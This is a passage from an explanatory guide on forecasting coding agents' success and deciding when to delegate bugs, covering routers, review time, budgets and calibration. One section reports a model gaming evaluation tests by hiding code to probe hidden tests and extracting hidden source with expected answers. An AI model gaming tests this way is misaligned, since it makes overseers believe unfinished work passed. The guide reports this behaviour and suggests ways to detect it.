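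This explanation is plausible, but SWE-Router's results don't confirm it. If the partial runs had revealed which issues were hard for the cheap agent, AUROC should have risen along with Route-AUC, but it hardly changed on SWE-bench Verified. The partial runs may instead have helped to identify issues that Gemini could fix, or the improvement in Route-AUC may have been luck. Researchers could help to settle this by running the cheap agent several times on each issue and checking whether the predictions tracked its per-issue success rate.

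### Reading another model's activations

The activation probes in the last section don't normally work for closed models. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using one model's activations to predict whether other models will succeed. An open model processes the request without writing an answer, and a small neural network turns the open model's activations into a success probability for each candidate. The candidates can include closed models such as Claude and GPT.

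For some open candidates, another model's activations predicted success better than the candidate's own. The best predictions generally came from the largest open model tested, which had 122 billion parameters, although one with 35 billion did nearly as well.

Varshney and colleagues compared this router with text-only ones on three pools of models. The accuracies below are for routing without regard to cost.

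| | 11 frontier models | 20 small models | 9 mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, best text-only predictor | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Average AUROC, activations | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 65.4% | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of the best text-only router | 73.7% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy of the activation router | 76.3% | 75.4% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 89.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

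Activations improved the predictions in every pool. On the frontier models, the router also cost 74% less than always using the most expensive model. But better predictions didn't always lead to better choices. In the mixed pool, AUROC rose by 0.07, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Separating easy questions from hard ones doesn't necessarily help the router choose between models on the same question. The models in the mixed pool also disagreed on only 35% of questions, so the router had fewer chances to improve on the best single model.

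The activation router lost its advantage in accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark. Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, from the training data and tested the routers on it. The activation router's accuracy was 44.3% when the training data included such questions and 32.9% when it didn't, the same as one text-only router. The activation router still had the better AUROC, 0.64 against at most 0.55 for the others.

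### Predicting what an answer will cost

Most routers assign each model a fixed cost per request. But models that reason before answering can write far more on some problems than on others. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a given model's 90th-percentile answer is 11 to 121 times as long as its 10th-percentile answer. A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive on some problems.

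In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) used the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether each candidate model would succeed and how much it would write. They tested five candidates on nine sets of problems, counting the same model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate candidates.

They compared this with a router that had the same success predictions but assumed each candidate's answer would be its median length. At equal accuracy, predicting the length saved 9% to 33% on eight of the nine sets. Knowing the actual lengths in advance would have saved 29% to 61% on those sets. There was little to save on the ninth set, where the answers were short and similar in length.

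On four of the nine sets, including LiveCodeBench, the activation router also cost 6.8% to 18.5% less at equal accuracy than a router built on a text-embedding model of the same size. On the other five, the text router was never significantly better. The model that reads the request can be small, since one with 1.7 billion parameters saved about as much as one with 14 billion.

However, the savings came from using cheaper candidates where possible, not from finding better answers. On seven of the nine sets, the router's most accurate setting scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single candidate. In such cases, if the engineer cares mainly about a correct fix, she would do better to use that candidate every time.

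Milios and Pal predicted the length of single answers, including one-shot software patches. The cost of an agent's run also depends on what it finds in the code and how often it retries. SWE-Router uses an average cost for each model, so it can't identify issues that the cheap agent is likely to solve only after an unusually long and expensive run.

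## Deciding whether to delegate

When an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a bug, delegating may or may not make sense. The engineer can decide by comparing how much of her own time she would expect to spend on the bug with and without the agent.

Suppose a bug would take a developer 60 minutes to fix by hand. If she delegates it, she spends 15 minutes briefing the agent and reviewing its patch. If the patch is wrong, she notices and does the whole job herself. Delegation therefore takes an average of $15 + 60(1-p)$ minutes, where $p$ is the agent's success probability. That is less than 60 minutes when $p$ is above 15/60, or 25%. This calculation ignores the price of the run.

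But reviewers miss some failures. Suppose one in five gets past her and takes 300 minutes in all to deal with, because someone has to trace the fault, undo the damage and fix the bug. The average failure now takes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 108 minutes, and delegation saves time only if $p$ is above 58%.

In general, if a task takes $H$ minutes by hand, briefing and review take $R$, and a failure costs another $L$ on average, the threshold is

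$$p^* = 1 - \frac{H-R}{L}.$$

The table keeps $H$ at 60 and $R$ at 15.

| What happens after a failure | Average cost $L$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| She always notices, and repairs the patch in 20 minutes | 20 | None, delegation always saves time |
| She always notices, and redoes the job by hand | 60 | 25% |
| She misses one in five, at 300 minutes each | 108 | 58% |
| She misses 3%, at 40 hours each | 130 | 65% |
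| She misses half, at 300 minutes each | 180 | 75% |

A figure of 3% is realistic for rare disasters. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals rated GPT-5's failures on office tasks and judged that about 3% of them would have been catastrophic if someone had used the output, such as a wrong diagnosis.

They also measured the times in the formula. Their 220 tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's work took 109, so trying the model first saves time only if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time, assuming the professional always notices a failure and redoes the task. Professionals preferred GPT-4o's work to a human expert's only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed them down. o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have roughly broken even, and GPT-5, at 39.0%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast.

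These models are old, and work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that GPT-5's speedup could range from 1.12x to 3.56x, depending on how much work the rejected drafts need.

Task length also matters. A 15-minute fix isn't worth delegating if the overhead is 15 minutes, even to an agent that always succeeds. If all the times grow in proportion to the task, the threshold stays the same and METR's formula gives the longest task worth delegating. For the invented agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, that limit is about 47 hours at a threshold of 25% and 8 hours at 58%.

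Someone else may bear the consequences of the engineer's mistakes. If missed failures don't affect her, a failure takes up only 48 minutes of her time on average, and her own threshold falls to 6%. When the chance of success is between 6% and 58%, delegating saves her time, but her employer loses more than she saves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI* and find that workers can delegate too much and check too little without making any error of judgement.

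### What a forecasting error costs

A wrong forecast costs nothing unless it changes the decision. If it does, the loss is $L$ times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With the threshold at 58%:

| True chance | Forecast | Decision | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | Delegate | 0 |
| 65% | 45% | Do it by hand | 7 |
| 55% | 75% | Delegate | 4 |
| 35% | 70% | Delegate | 25 |
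| 20% | 40% | Do it by hand | 0 |

A forecast that is off by 20 points can change the decision only if the true chance of success is within 20 points of the threshold, and very close to the threshold a wrong decision loses little time. Large errors that cross the threshold waste the most time. In the fourth row, which uses GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast and actual success rate from Kaddour and colleagues' test, an engineer who believed the forecasts would lose about 25 minutes per bug.

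A weak forecast is worth having when the base rate is close to the threshold for delegating. With only a bug's description, she can move her forecast perhaps ten points from the base rate. If the base rate is 35%, her forecasts will fall between 25% and 45%, so regardless of the description she should delegate everything if the threshold is 25% and nothing if it is 58%. If the base rate is 55% and the threshold is 58%, the same ten points would decide many cases.

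### How long to spend checking

The engineer can miss fewer failures by reviewing for longer. Lijo treats checking as a search, in which the chance of still having missed a fault after $V$ minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. Here $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If a missed failure costs $C$ minutes and a failure she catches costs $H$, the best time to spend is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{C-H},$$

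where $q = 1-p$ is the chance of failure. When $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, checking isn't worth the time.

If the engineer spends 10 of her 15 minutes on review and misses one failure in five, $\kappa$ is 6.2 minutes and $q^\dagger$ is 2.6%. When the agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug, she should review the patch for about 18 minutes instead of 10, which would cut the share of failures she misses from 20% to 5%. Reviewing for the best length of time lowers her threshold for delegating from 58% to about 49%, so longer reviews let her delegate more bugs.

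She could stop checking altogether if the agent failed less than 2.6% of the time. But to be 95% confident of that, she would first have to check about 115 patches of the same kind and find nothing wrong with any of them.

An overconfident forecast can spoil both the decision to delegate and the decision about how hard to check the work. Lijo tested the effect on checking by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs written by another model, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. The prompt also stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the result may not carry over to human reviewers, who have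 to judge those costs themselves.

The evidence on people is mixed, but assuming that an engineer misses only one failure in five may be optimistic. Huang and colleagues took one clinician's X-ray readings from a public dataset and fitted their model to them. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time than alone. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is very rough because there were so few cases, but an engineer who caught only 9% of failures would need a success probability of 84% before delegating.

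### Google's filter for bug reports

Google has tested a delegation threshold on its own code. In *Abstain and Validate* (2026, first released in October 2025), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues ran a repair agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs that people had reported. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could take up to 25 steps. A run succeeded if the patch passed a hidden test that had failed before the fix. The average success rate was 11.29%, and at least one run succeeded for 47 of the bugs (27%).

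Before any repair, a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read only the bug report and predicted "success" or "failure". The forecast was the probability it assigned to the word "success". If this was below 0.5, the system abstained, which means that it left the bug to people. The researchers tried two prompts:

- The prompt without guidelines contained the bug's title and description, the agent's tools and the step limit.
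- The prompt with guidelines added five signs of a fixable bug, such as a precise location in the code and a small, local fix. The researchers wrote these after reading 50 other bug reports.

Among the bugs that the system accepted, the agent's success rate was 16.81% with the first prompt and 21.05% with the second, which included guidelines. The paper's headline figure of 0.21 is the second rate, rounded.

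With that prompt, the system accepted 16.5% of the unfixable bugs (its false positive rate). The paper doesn't report how many fixable bugs the system rejected, but the percentages imply 30 of the 47. It accepted 17 fixable bugs and 21 unfixable ones. The agent would have succeeded in about 9% of runs on the rejected bugs, so the filter does separate better prospects from worse ones, but at this threshold it rejects more than half of the fixable bugs.

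A forecast of 0.5 didn't correspond to a 50% chance of success. Cambronero and colleagues point out that filtering only requires ranking the bugs, and they chose the threshold by testing it on other bugs. An engineer would have to recalibrate the forecasts before comparing them with her break-even probability.

The filter works better when combined with checks on the finished patches. The system first discards patches that break the build or existing tests. A model then describes what a correct fix should do, and a second model call judges the patch against that description. Keeping only patches with a confidence score above the 75th percentile raised the success rate to 0.35 and left 25 bugs. Raising the cutoff to the 90th percentile increased the success rate to 0.53 but left only 12 bugs.

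The next table applies the engineer's times to these results, assuming that a person spends 15 minutes reviewing one surviving patch per bug, notices every failure, and takes 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Minutes saved per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | −8 |
| Bug report, without guidelines | Not given | 17% | −5 |
| Bug report, with guidelines | 38 | 21% | −2 |
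| With guidelines, plus patch checks | 25 | 35% | 6 |
| With guidelines, plus strict patch checks | 12 | 53% | 17 |

On these assumptions, the advance forecast reduces the waste but doesn't make delegation worthwhile. The patch checks do make it worthwhile, but if the reviewer missed one failure in five and each miss took up 300 minutes, even 53% would be too low. The 53% is also imprecise, since with only 12 bugs its standard error could be as large as 14 percentage points.

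The patch checks can also contain the same misreading of the bug report as the patch. One report asked for a change to how numbers appear in a particular case. The agent made the change in every case, and the model's description of a correct fix left out the restriction, so the bad patch passed.

The models in the study are several generations old, and a current agent would probably fix more of these bugs. That would change the useful threshold and might change which reports are worth turning away. All 174 bugs had a known fix of fewer than 150 changed lines, so the study doesn't show how well the filter works on reports that need a much larger change or none.

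### Deferring to a person

The example so far has assumed that the engineer's own fixes always work. If she sometimes fails too, she also needs to estimate her own chance of success before deciding to fix a bug herself instead of giving it to the agent.

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. A system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. If only accuracy matters, the standard rule is to defer when the expert is more likely than the model to be right on that case. A low forecast for the agent is therefore not enough reason to give the task to a person. If the agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug and the only available colleague has a 20% chance, the agent is the better choice.

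We can add time to this rule as before. Suppose a failed fix by the engineer goes unnoticed at first and then takes up 300 minutes, the same as an agent's failure that she misses.

| Her chance of success by hand | Threshold for the agent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 58% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 70% | 25% |

She should therefore give an agent with a 45% chance of success a bug that she would fix 90% of the time, but not one that she would fix 95% of the time. She should be wary of withholding every bug that looks hard for the agent, because many of those will be hard for her too.

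A person's own chance of success also changes. Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier work treats a person's reliability as fixed, although people get tired. Their method uses an expert's recent results to predict how reliable they will be next. It made better deferral decisions than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection.

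Some recent work lets language-model agents ask for help. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), each of several agents chooses in every round whether to continue by itself or adopt a human expert's solution. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) trains an agent to call on an expert when it gets stuck, for example when it is searching the surface for stone and needs to be told to dig down. These agents decide during the task, after they have seen some of the difficulty. Researchers seem to have rarely tested forecasting both the agent's and the person's chances beforehand and then giving the whole task to one of them.

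### Spending a fixed budget

An engineer with a long backlog of bugs may run out of budget before an agent has fixed them all. She could save tokens by choosing tasks well or by stopping runs that are going badly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two by replaying recorded runs, with the aim of solving as many tasks as possible within a token budget. Each time a policy chose a task, the replay drew one of that task's recorded runs at random and counted its tokens against the budget. Solved tasks were removed from the pool.

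With 2 million tokens to spend on 500 SWE-bench tasks, the results for a small Qwen model were:

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Try each task in turn | 53.0 |
| Start from another model's results and update after each run | 162.0 |
| Fixed order, based on another model's results | 166.6 |
| Oracle that knows every success rate | 172.9 |

The fixed order ranks tasks by the other model's success rate divided by the average cost of a run. It did so well because the two models mostly succeeded on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. Borrowed results are less useful when the models or tasks differ more. On another set of tasks, a larger Qwen model solved 52.5 tasks with no starting information and 46.1 with the results of Llama models as the starting point.

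The gains are somewhat overstated, because every policy except the one that tries each task in turn used average run costs from the full records, which an engineer wouldn't have in advance. She would also need a test that immediately shows whether a run has succeeded.

In another test, a monitor could stop runs by the other small model after five turns, and only the tokens used up to that point counted toward the budget. Depending on the budget, this solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, and no more than trying each in turn. Combining the monitor with good task choice didn't help either.

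In simulations of monitors with known accuracy, adding a monitor to good task choice helped only if its within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors score between 0.50 and 0.55 this early in a run. For the larger Qwen model, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

One reason may be that choosing tasks well leaves few failing runs for a monitor to stop. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of runs on the chosen tasks, and a monitor stops half of the runs that would fail and a quarter of those that would succeed. Out of 100 runs, it would stop 10 that would have failed and 20 that would have succeeded. This hypothetical monitor would have a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.68, much better than the real monitors.

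These results come from replays of coding benchmarks, and a monitor might do better on very long runs, where stopping early saves more. But for an ordinary backlog, the engineer should focus on choosing which bugs to give the agent.

### When to try instead of predict

Forecasting takes time too, and sometimes it is easier to run the agent and see. The most that a forecast can be worth is what the engineer would gain from knowing the outcome in advance. For an agent that fixes 35% of her bugs, with 60 minutes for a fix by hand:

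| Situation | Best choice without a forecast | Most a forecast can save per bug |
|---|---|---|
| A test checks the patch, and delegation takes 2 minutes | Delegate everything | 1.3 minutes |
| Delegation takes 15 minutes, and she notices every failure | Delegate everything | 10 minutes |
| Delegation takes 15 minutes, and she misses one failure in five | Delegate nothing | 16 minutes |

In the first case, a perfect forecast would save her only 2 minutes on each of the 65% of bugs that the agent fails to fix. Reading a bug report carefully enough to make a forecast would take longer than that. In the last case, she could use a forecast to find the bugs worth delegating, which she would otherwise fix by hand.

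A developer should simply try the agent when a run is cheap and its result is easy to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists ease of checking among the task properties that matter for delegation, and gives formal proofs and formal verification of code as examples of work that a program can check. If a bug comes with a test that reproduces it, much of the review is automatic. If it doesn't, writing one may be a better use of the developer's time than improving the forecast of whether the agent will succeed, although a patch can pass the test and still break something else.

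If the first run fails, she has to decide whether to try again, and the original forecast is too high for the second run. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would make professionals 1.39 times as fast if they kept retrying until it succeeded, but this assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. In the earlier example of the two-hour bug, one failure lowered that chance from 81% to 24%. If review takes 15 minutes and she notices every failure, a second run is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 12.5%, so she should try again. If review takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 33% and she should fix the bug herself.

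Trying first is also a bad idea when a failed run can do damage before anyone reviews it. The engineer can throw away a bad patch to a copy of the code, but she can't take back an email to customers. For tasks like the email, she needs the forecast before she starts the agent, even if the run costs little.

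## Why a forecast that worked stops working

Suppose the engineer has kept a record for several months, and the agent has fixed about 80% of the bugs she gave an 80% chance of being fixed. Then the figure drops to 65%. The cause could be a change in how she measures success, in the bugs themselves, in the agent or in what she chooses to delegate, and each needs a different remedy.

### Passing the tests is not the whole job

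Predictors fitted to a benchmark estimate whether a patch will pass its tests, but a patch can pass them without being good enough to use. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by agents, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether an agent or a person had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged, so METR scaled the agents' results by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing patches. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

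If a predictor gives a bug fix an 80% chance of passing the tests, and half of passing patches need more work, the chance of a usable patch is about 40%. That is below the 58% threshold in the last section's main example, even though the forecast was right about the tests. The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, so a current agent that can respond to review may do better. The engineer also can't make the same adjustment for every agent, because GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

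Tests can reject good work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, whose name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task, for instance, describes one fault but has tests for three.

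The 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate between 5% and 10%. In a later audit, OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so they may reject valid solutions.

METR's maintainers found less of this problem. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and thought the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also turned down many patches that passed the tests, so they would probably turn down some that a faulty test had rejected.

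The engineer can tell these problems apart by recording whether each patch passes the tests and whether she accepts it. If patches pass about as often as she forecast but she accepts far fewer, she has been forecasting test results instead of acceptance. If she keeps accepting patches that fail a test, the test is too strict. In both cases she should recalibrate her forecasts against her own decisions.

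### When the agent games the tests

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

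The horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these runs. The last two columns below apply METR's formula with an assumed slope of 0.8.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance on a 2-hour task | Chance on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 80% | 43% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 95% | 77% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 98% | Over 90% |

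METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs, for example, removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A patch that passes the engineer's tests by cheating is no use to her, so the top row seems the right one to use. But it may understate what the model can do, because it counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure. An agent that finds no way to cheat in her repository might do the work properly. METR also thinks prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating could be quite different in her work.

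She can look for cheating by hiding one test from the agent. If patches pass the visible tests but often fail the hidden one, the agent may be cheating or making honest mistakes, and she has to read some patches to find out which.

### A task that is harder or easier than it looks

Sometimes the forecast is wrong because the description leaves out something important about the task. Krsteski and Meyer look for such tasks by comparing the difficulty they predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the difficulty they fitted to agents' results, $z_t$:

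$$r_t = z_t - \hat z_t.$$

Both difficulties are measured in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. If the gap $r_t$ is positive, agents found the task harder than predicted, perhaps because it is infeasible or the tests are faulty. If it is negative, they found the task easier, perhaps because the models had seen the solution in training. The paper's examples are the two Django tasks from the section on difficulty, both taken from OpenAI's audit, which had the same predicted difficulty but success rates of 9% and 72%.

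| | django-14725 | django-11451 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted difficulty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty from agents' results | 1.46 | −0.51 |
| Gap | +1.41 | −0.56 |
| What OpenAI found | The tests need a parameter that the issue doesn't ask for | GPT-5.2 could reproduce the original fix |

Both gaps have the expected sign, but that would happen by luck a quarter of the time. The predictor's ordinary errors are also large. If we treat its rank correlation of 0.4 on familiar benchmarks as an ordinary correlation, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.92. About 6% of tasks would then have a gap of +1.41 or more, and 27% a gap of −0.56 or less. The gap for django-11451 is therefore very weak evidence of anything unusual. People can use gaps like these to decide which tasks to inspect first, but not as a substitute for inspecting them.

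The gap for a task also depends on which agents tried it. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. While working on django-14725, the model recalled that the missing parameter was added to Django around version 4.1. This information makes an otherwise nearly infeasible task much easier.

An agent that remembers public fixes will do worse in a private repository than its benchmark results suggest. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about SWE-bench tasks, all three repeated an original fix or specific details of a task. An engineer who judges agents by their results on public code can check for this by comparing an agent's success on public bugs from before and after the model's training cutoff.

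If several different agents fail on one of her own bugs that she gave each a 90% chance of fixing, she should check that the bug report contains everything the tests require before she lowers her other forecasts.

### The agent changes

A new model or scaffold can make old results misleading even if the tasks stay the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) predicted agents' overall scores on eight benchmarks from their results on some of the tasks, using weights fitted to other agents. With the best choice of tasks, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.90 when some of those other agents used the same scaffold as the agent being predicted. This fell to 0.71 for agents that arrived later and 0.65 for agents in an unfamiliar scaffold. On one web benchmark it fell below zero, which is worse than predicting the average score for every agent. The predicted ranking of the agents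 stayed much more accurate, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96.

That ranking used new results from each agent. An engineer who moves her models to another scaffold without testing them there can't rely on her old ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks match between two scaffolds, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates range from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents, with each model kept in its own scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. The engineer should therefore keep a separate record for each pairing of model and scaffold.

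Few studies seem to have directly measured how the order of task difficulty shifts between model generations, but there is indirect evidence. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted predictors to the weakest 50% or 70% of a set of language models, then tested the predictors on the strongest 30%. All but one of the methods did worse than averaging a model's results on a random sample of questions, because they relied on patterns in the weaker models' answers that didn't hold for the stronger ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that new models' benchmark scores were easier to predict when the training data included recently released models.

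Forecasts can have much larger errors when models start to work in a new way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a language model compare how different models solved the same easy tasks, then used these comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder tasks, with models from the previous six months as reference points. For coding models from late 2025 and early 2026, these predictions had a mean squared error of 0.14, while assuming that new models were no better than the old average gave an error of 2.14.

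The same method had failed on mathematics in early 2025, when the models to be predicted first included some that reason at length. The error was 0.24 for the three models that didn't reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did. The method underestimated the abilities of those five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If these are Rasch model units, it would forecast a 17% to 33% chance of success on a task where the true chance was 80%. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37.

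When a new agent is the cause, the engineer's forecasts should start to go wrong on a particular date and for many kinds of bug at once. She will notice quickly if the new agent is worse than she expects, but she may not notice for a long time if it is better, because she won't give an agent bugs she thinks it can't fix.

### The log contains only what she delegated

A benchmark doesn't represent the work that people delegate. SWE-bench contains only bugs that somebody fixed, and in METR's sample the human fixes changed an average of about 17 lines. A backlog also contains bugs that nobody has fixed, and some may have no good fix. The engineer's log partly solves this problem because it covers her repository, but it leaves out every bug she chose not to hand to the agent.

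Suppose she has 100 bugs in date handling. She knows exactly what the code should do for only half of them, and she never writes down which ones. The agent can fix 90% of these clear bugs and 30% of the unclear ones. She delegates most of the clear bugs and keeps most of the unclear ones.

| | Clear | Unclear | Agent would fix | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs she delegates | 40 | 10 | 39 | 78% |
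| Bugs she keeps | 10 | 40 | 21 | 42% |
| All date bugs | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60% |

Only the top row appears in her log, so a predictor fitted to the log would forecast 78% for any date bug. That is correct for the bugs she chooses to delegate. But if she relies on the predictor to choose, she will also delegate the bugs she would have kept, and the agent will fix only 42% of those. With a threshold of 58%, delegating one of these bugs wastes about 18 minutes on average. A longer log wouldn't help if she kept choosing bugs the same way.

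The log can also understate an improvement. If a new agent fixes 70% of the unclear bugs, the success rate in the log rises only from 78% to 86%. On the bugs she keeps for herself, the agent's success rate would rise from 42% to 74%, which makes them worth delegating, but the log has no results for those bugs because she doesn't delegate them.

Selecting which tasks to rerun causes a similar problem. In Zhao's example, each task's probability of entering the data equals the agent's chance of success on it. An agent with a constant hazard then appears to have a falling hazard, with an estimated $k$ of 0.58 instead of 1. An engineer who reruns her agent on only some bugs could similarly misjudge how consistent it is.

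She may also start to delegate harder bugs after some good results, and her success rate would then fall even if all her forecasts were right. She should therefore compare results with her forecasts, not with last month's success rate. If she delegates 20 bugs with a forecast 90% chance of success and 20 with a 50% chance, she should expect 28 fixes, or a 70% success rate, with a standard deviation of 2.6 fixes.

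### Keeping the forecasts accurate

For each bug, the engineer should record:

- her forecast, before the run starts
- the exact version of the model and of the scaffold
- whether she chose the bug because of its forecast or at random
- whether the patch passed the tests, whether she accepted it, and any fault she found later.

The random choices are there to correct for selection. Every so often, she should give the agent a random sample of the bugs she would otherwise have kept. If she picks 10 of the 50 in the example, the agent will fix about four. Each of the 10 stands for five bugs, so the estimate for all 100 is

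$$\frac{39 + 5 \times 4}{100} = 59\%,$$

which is close to the true 60%. With such a small sample, the estimate could easily be seven or eight points off, but she would soon learn that 78% was wrong for the bugs she had been keeping. The 10 runs would waste about three hours in total. She should leave out any task where a failed run could do damage.

A forecaster needs enough results to tell a real change in an agent's performance from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes two runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 customer-service tasks, with identical settings. The agent solved 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second. Someone who had switched models between the two runs might have credited the new model with the improvement.

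To tell a true success rate of 80% from one of 65%, she needs about 50 results:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.842\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.80 - 0.65}\right)^2 \approx 50.$$

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at about 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real drop at about 80%. The table gives exact figures for three sample sizes.

| Results in the log | Suspect a drop at | False alarm if the rate is still 80% | Detection if the rate is 65% |
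|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 fixes or fewer | 3% | 40% |
| 50 | 35 fixes or fewer | 6% | 81% |
| 100 | 73 fixes or fewer | 6% | 96% |

These figures assume that she checks once, at the end. If she checked after every bug against a 5% limit, she would get many more false alarms. A sequential test avoids this. She keeps a running score that starts at zero, adding 0.56 for each failure and subtracting 0.21 for each success. These numbers are the logarithms of how much more likely each result is at 65% than at 80%. She stops when the score reaches either 2.77, which she takes to mean that the rate has dropped, or −1.56, which she takes to mean that it hasn't. Five failures in a row at the start would trigger an alarm. When the rate really has dropped to 65%, the sequential test needs about 31 results on average, with error rates similar to those of the 50-result test.

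Both methods assume that results are independent, so if one broken test environment causes 10 failures, she should fix the environment and leave those runs out. To detect a drop of this size in one kind of bug, she would need about 50 results for that kind.

When she changes the model or the scaffold, she can learn faster by running the new agent on old bugs, with the fixes removed from the repository's history. To compare agents on fewer tasks, Ndzomga recommends using only those that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and keeps the ranking nearly the same. But the success rate on these tasks doesn't show how the agent will do on the whole backlog, because they leave out the easiest and hardest bugs. To estimate that, she needs a random sample of about 30 bugs.

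She can then adjust her forecasts by Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, which adds the same number $b$ to the log odds of every forecast. She chooses $b$ so that the average adjusted forecast for the sample matches the agent's success rate on it. If $b$ is 1, a forecast of 50% becomes 73% and one of 80% becomes 92%. The adjustment doesn't change how the bugs rank by forecast chance of success, and that ranking may be wrong for the new agent.
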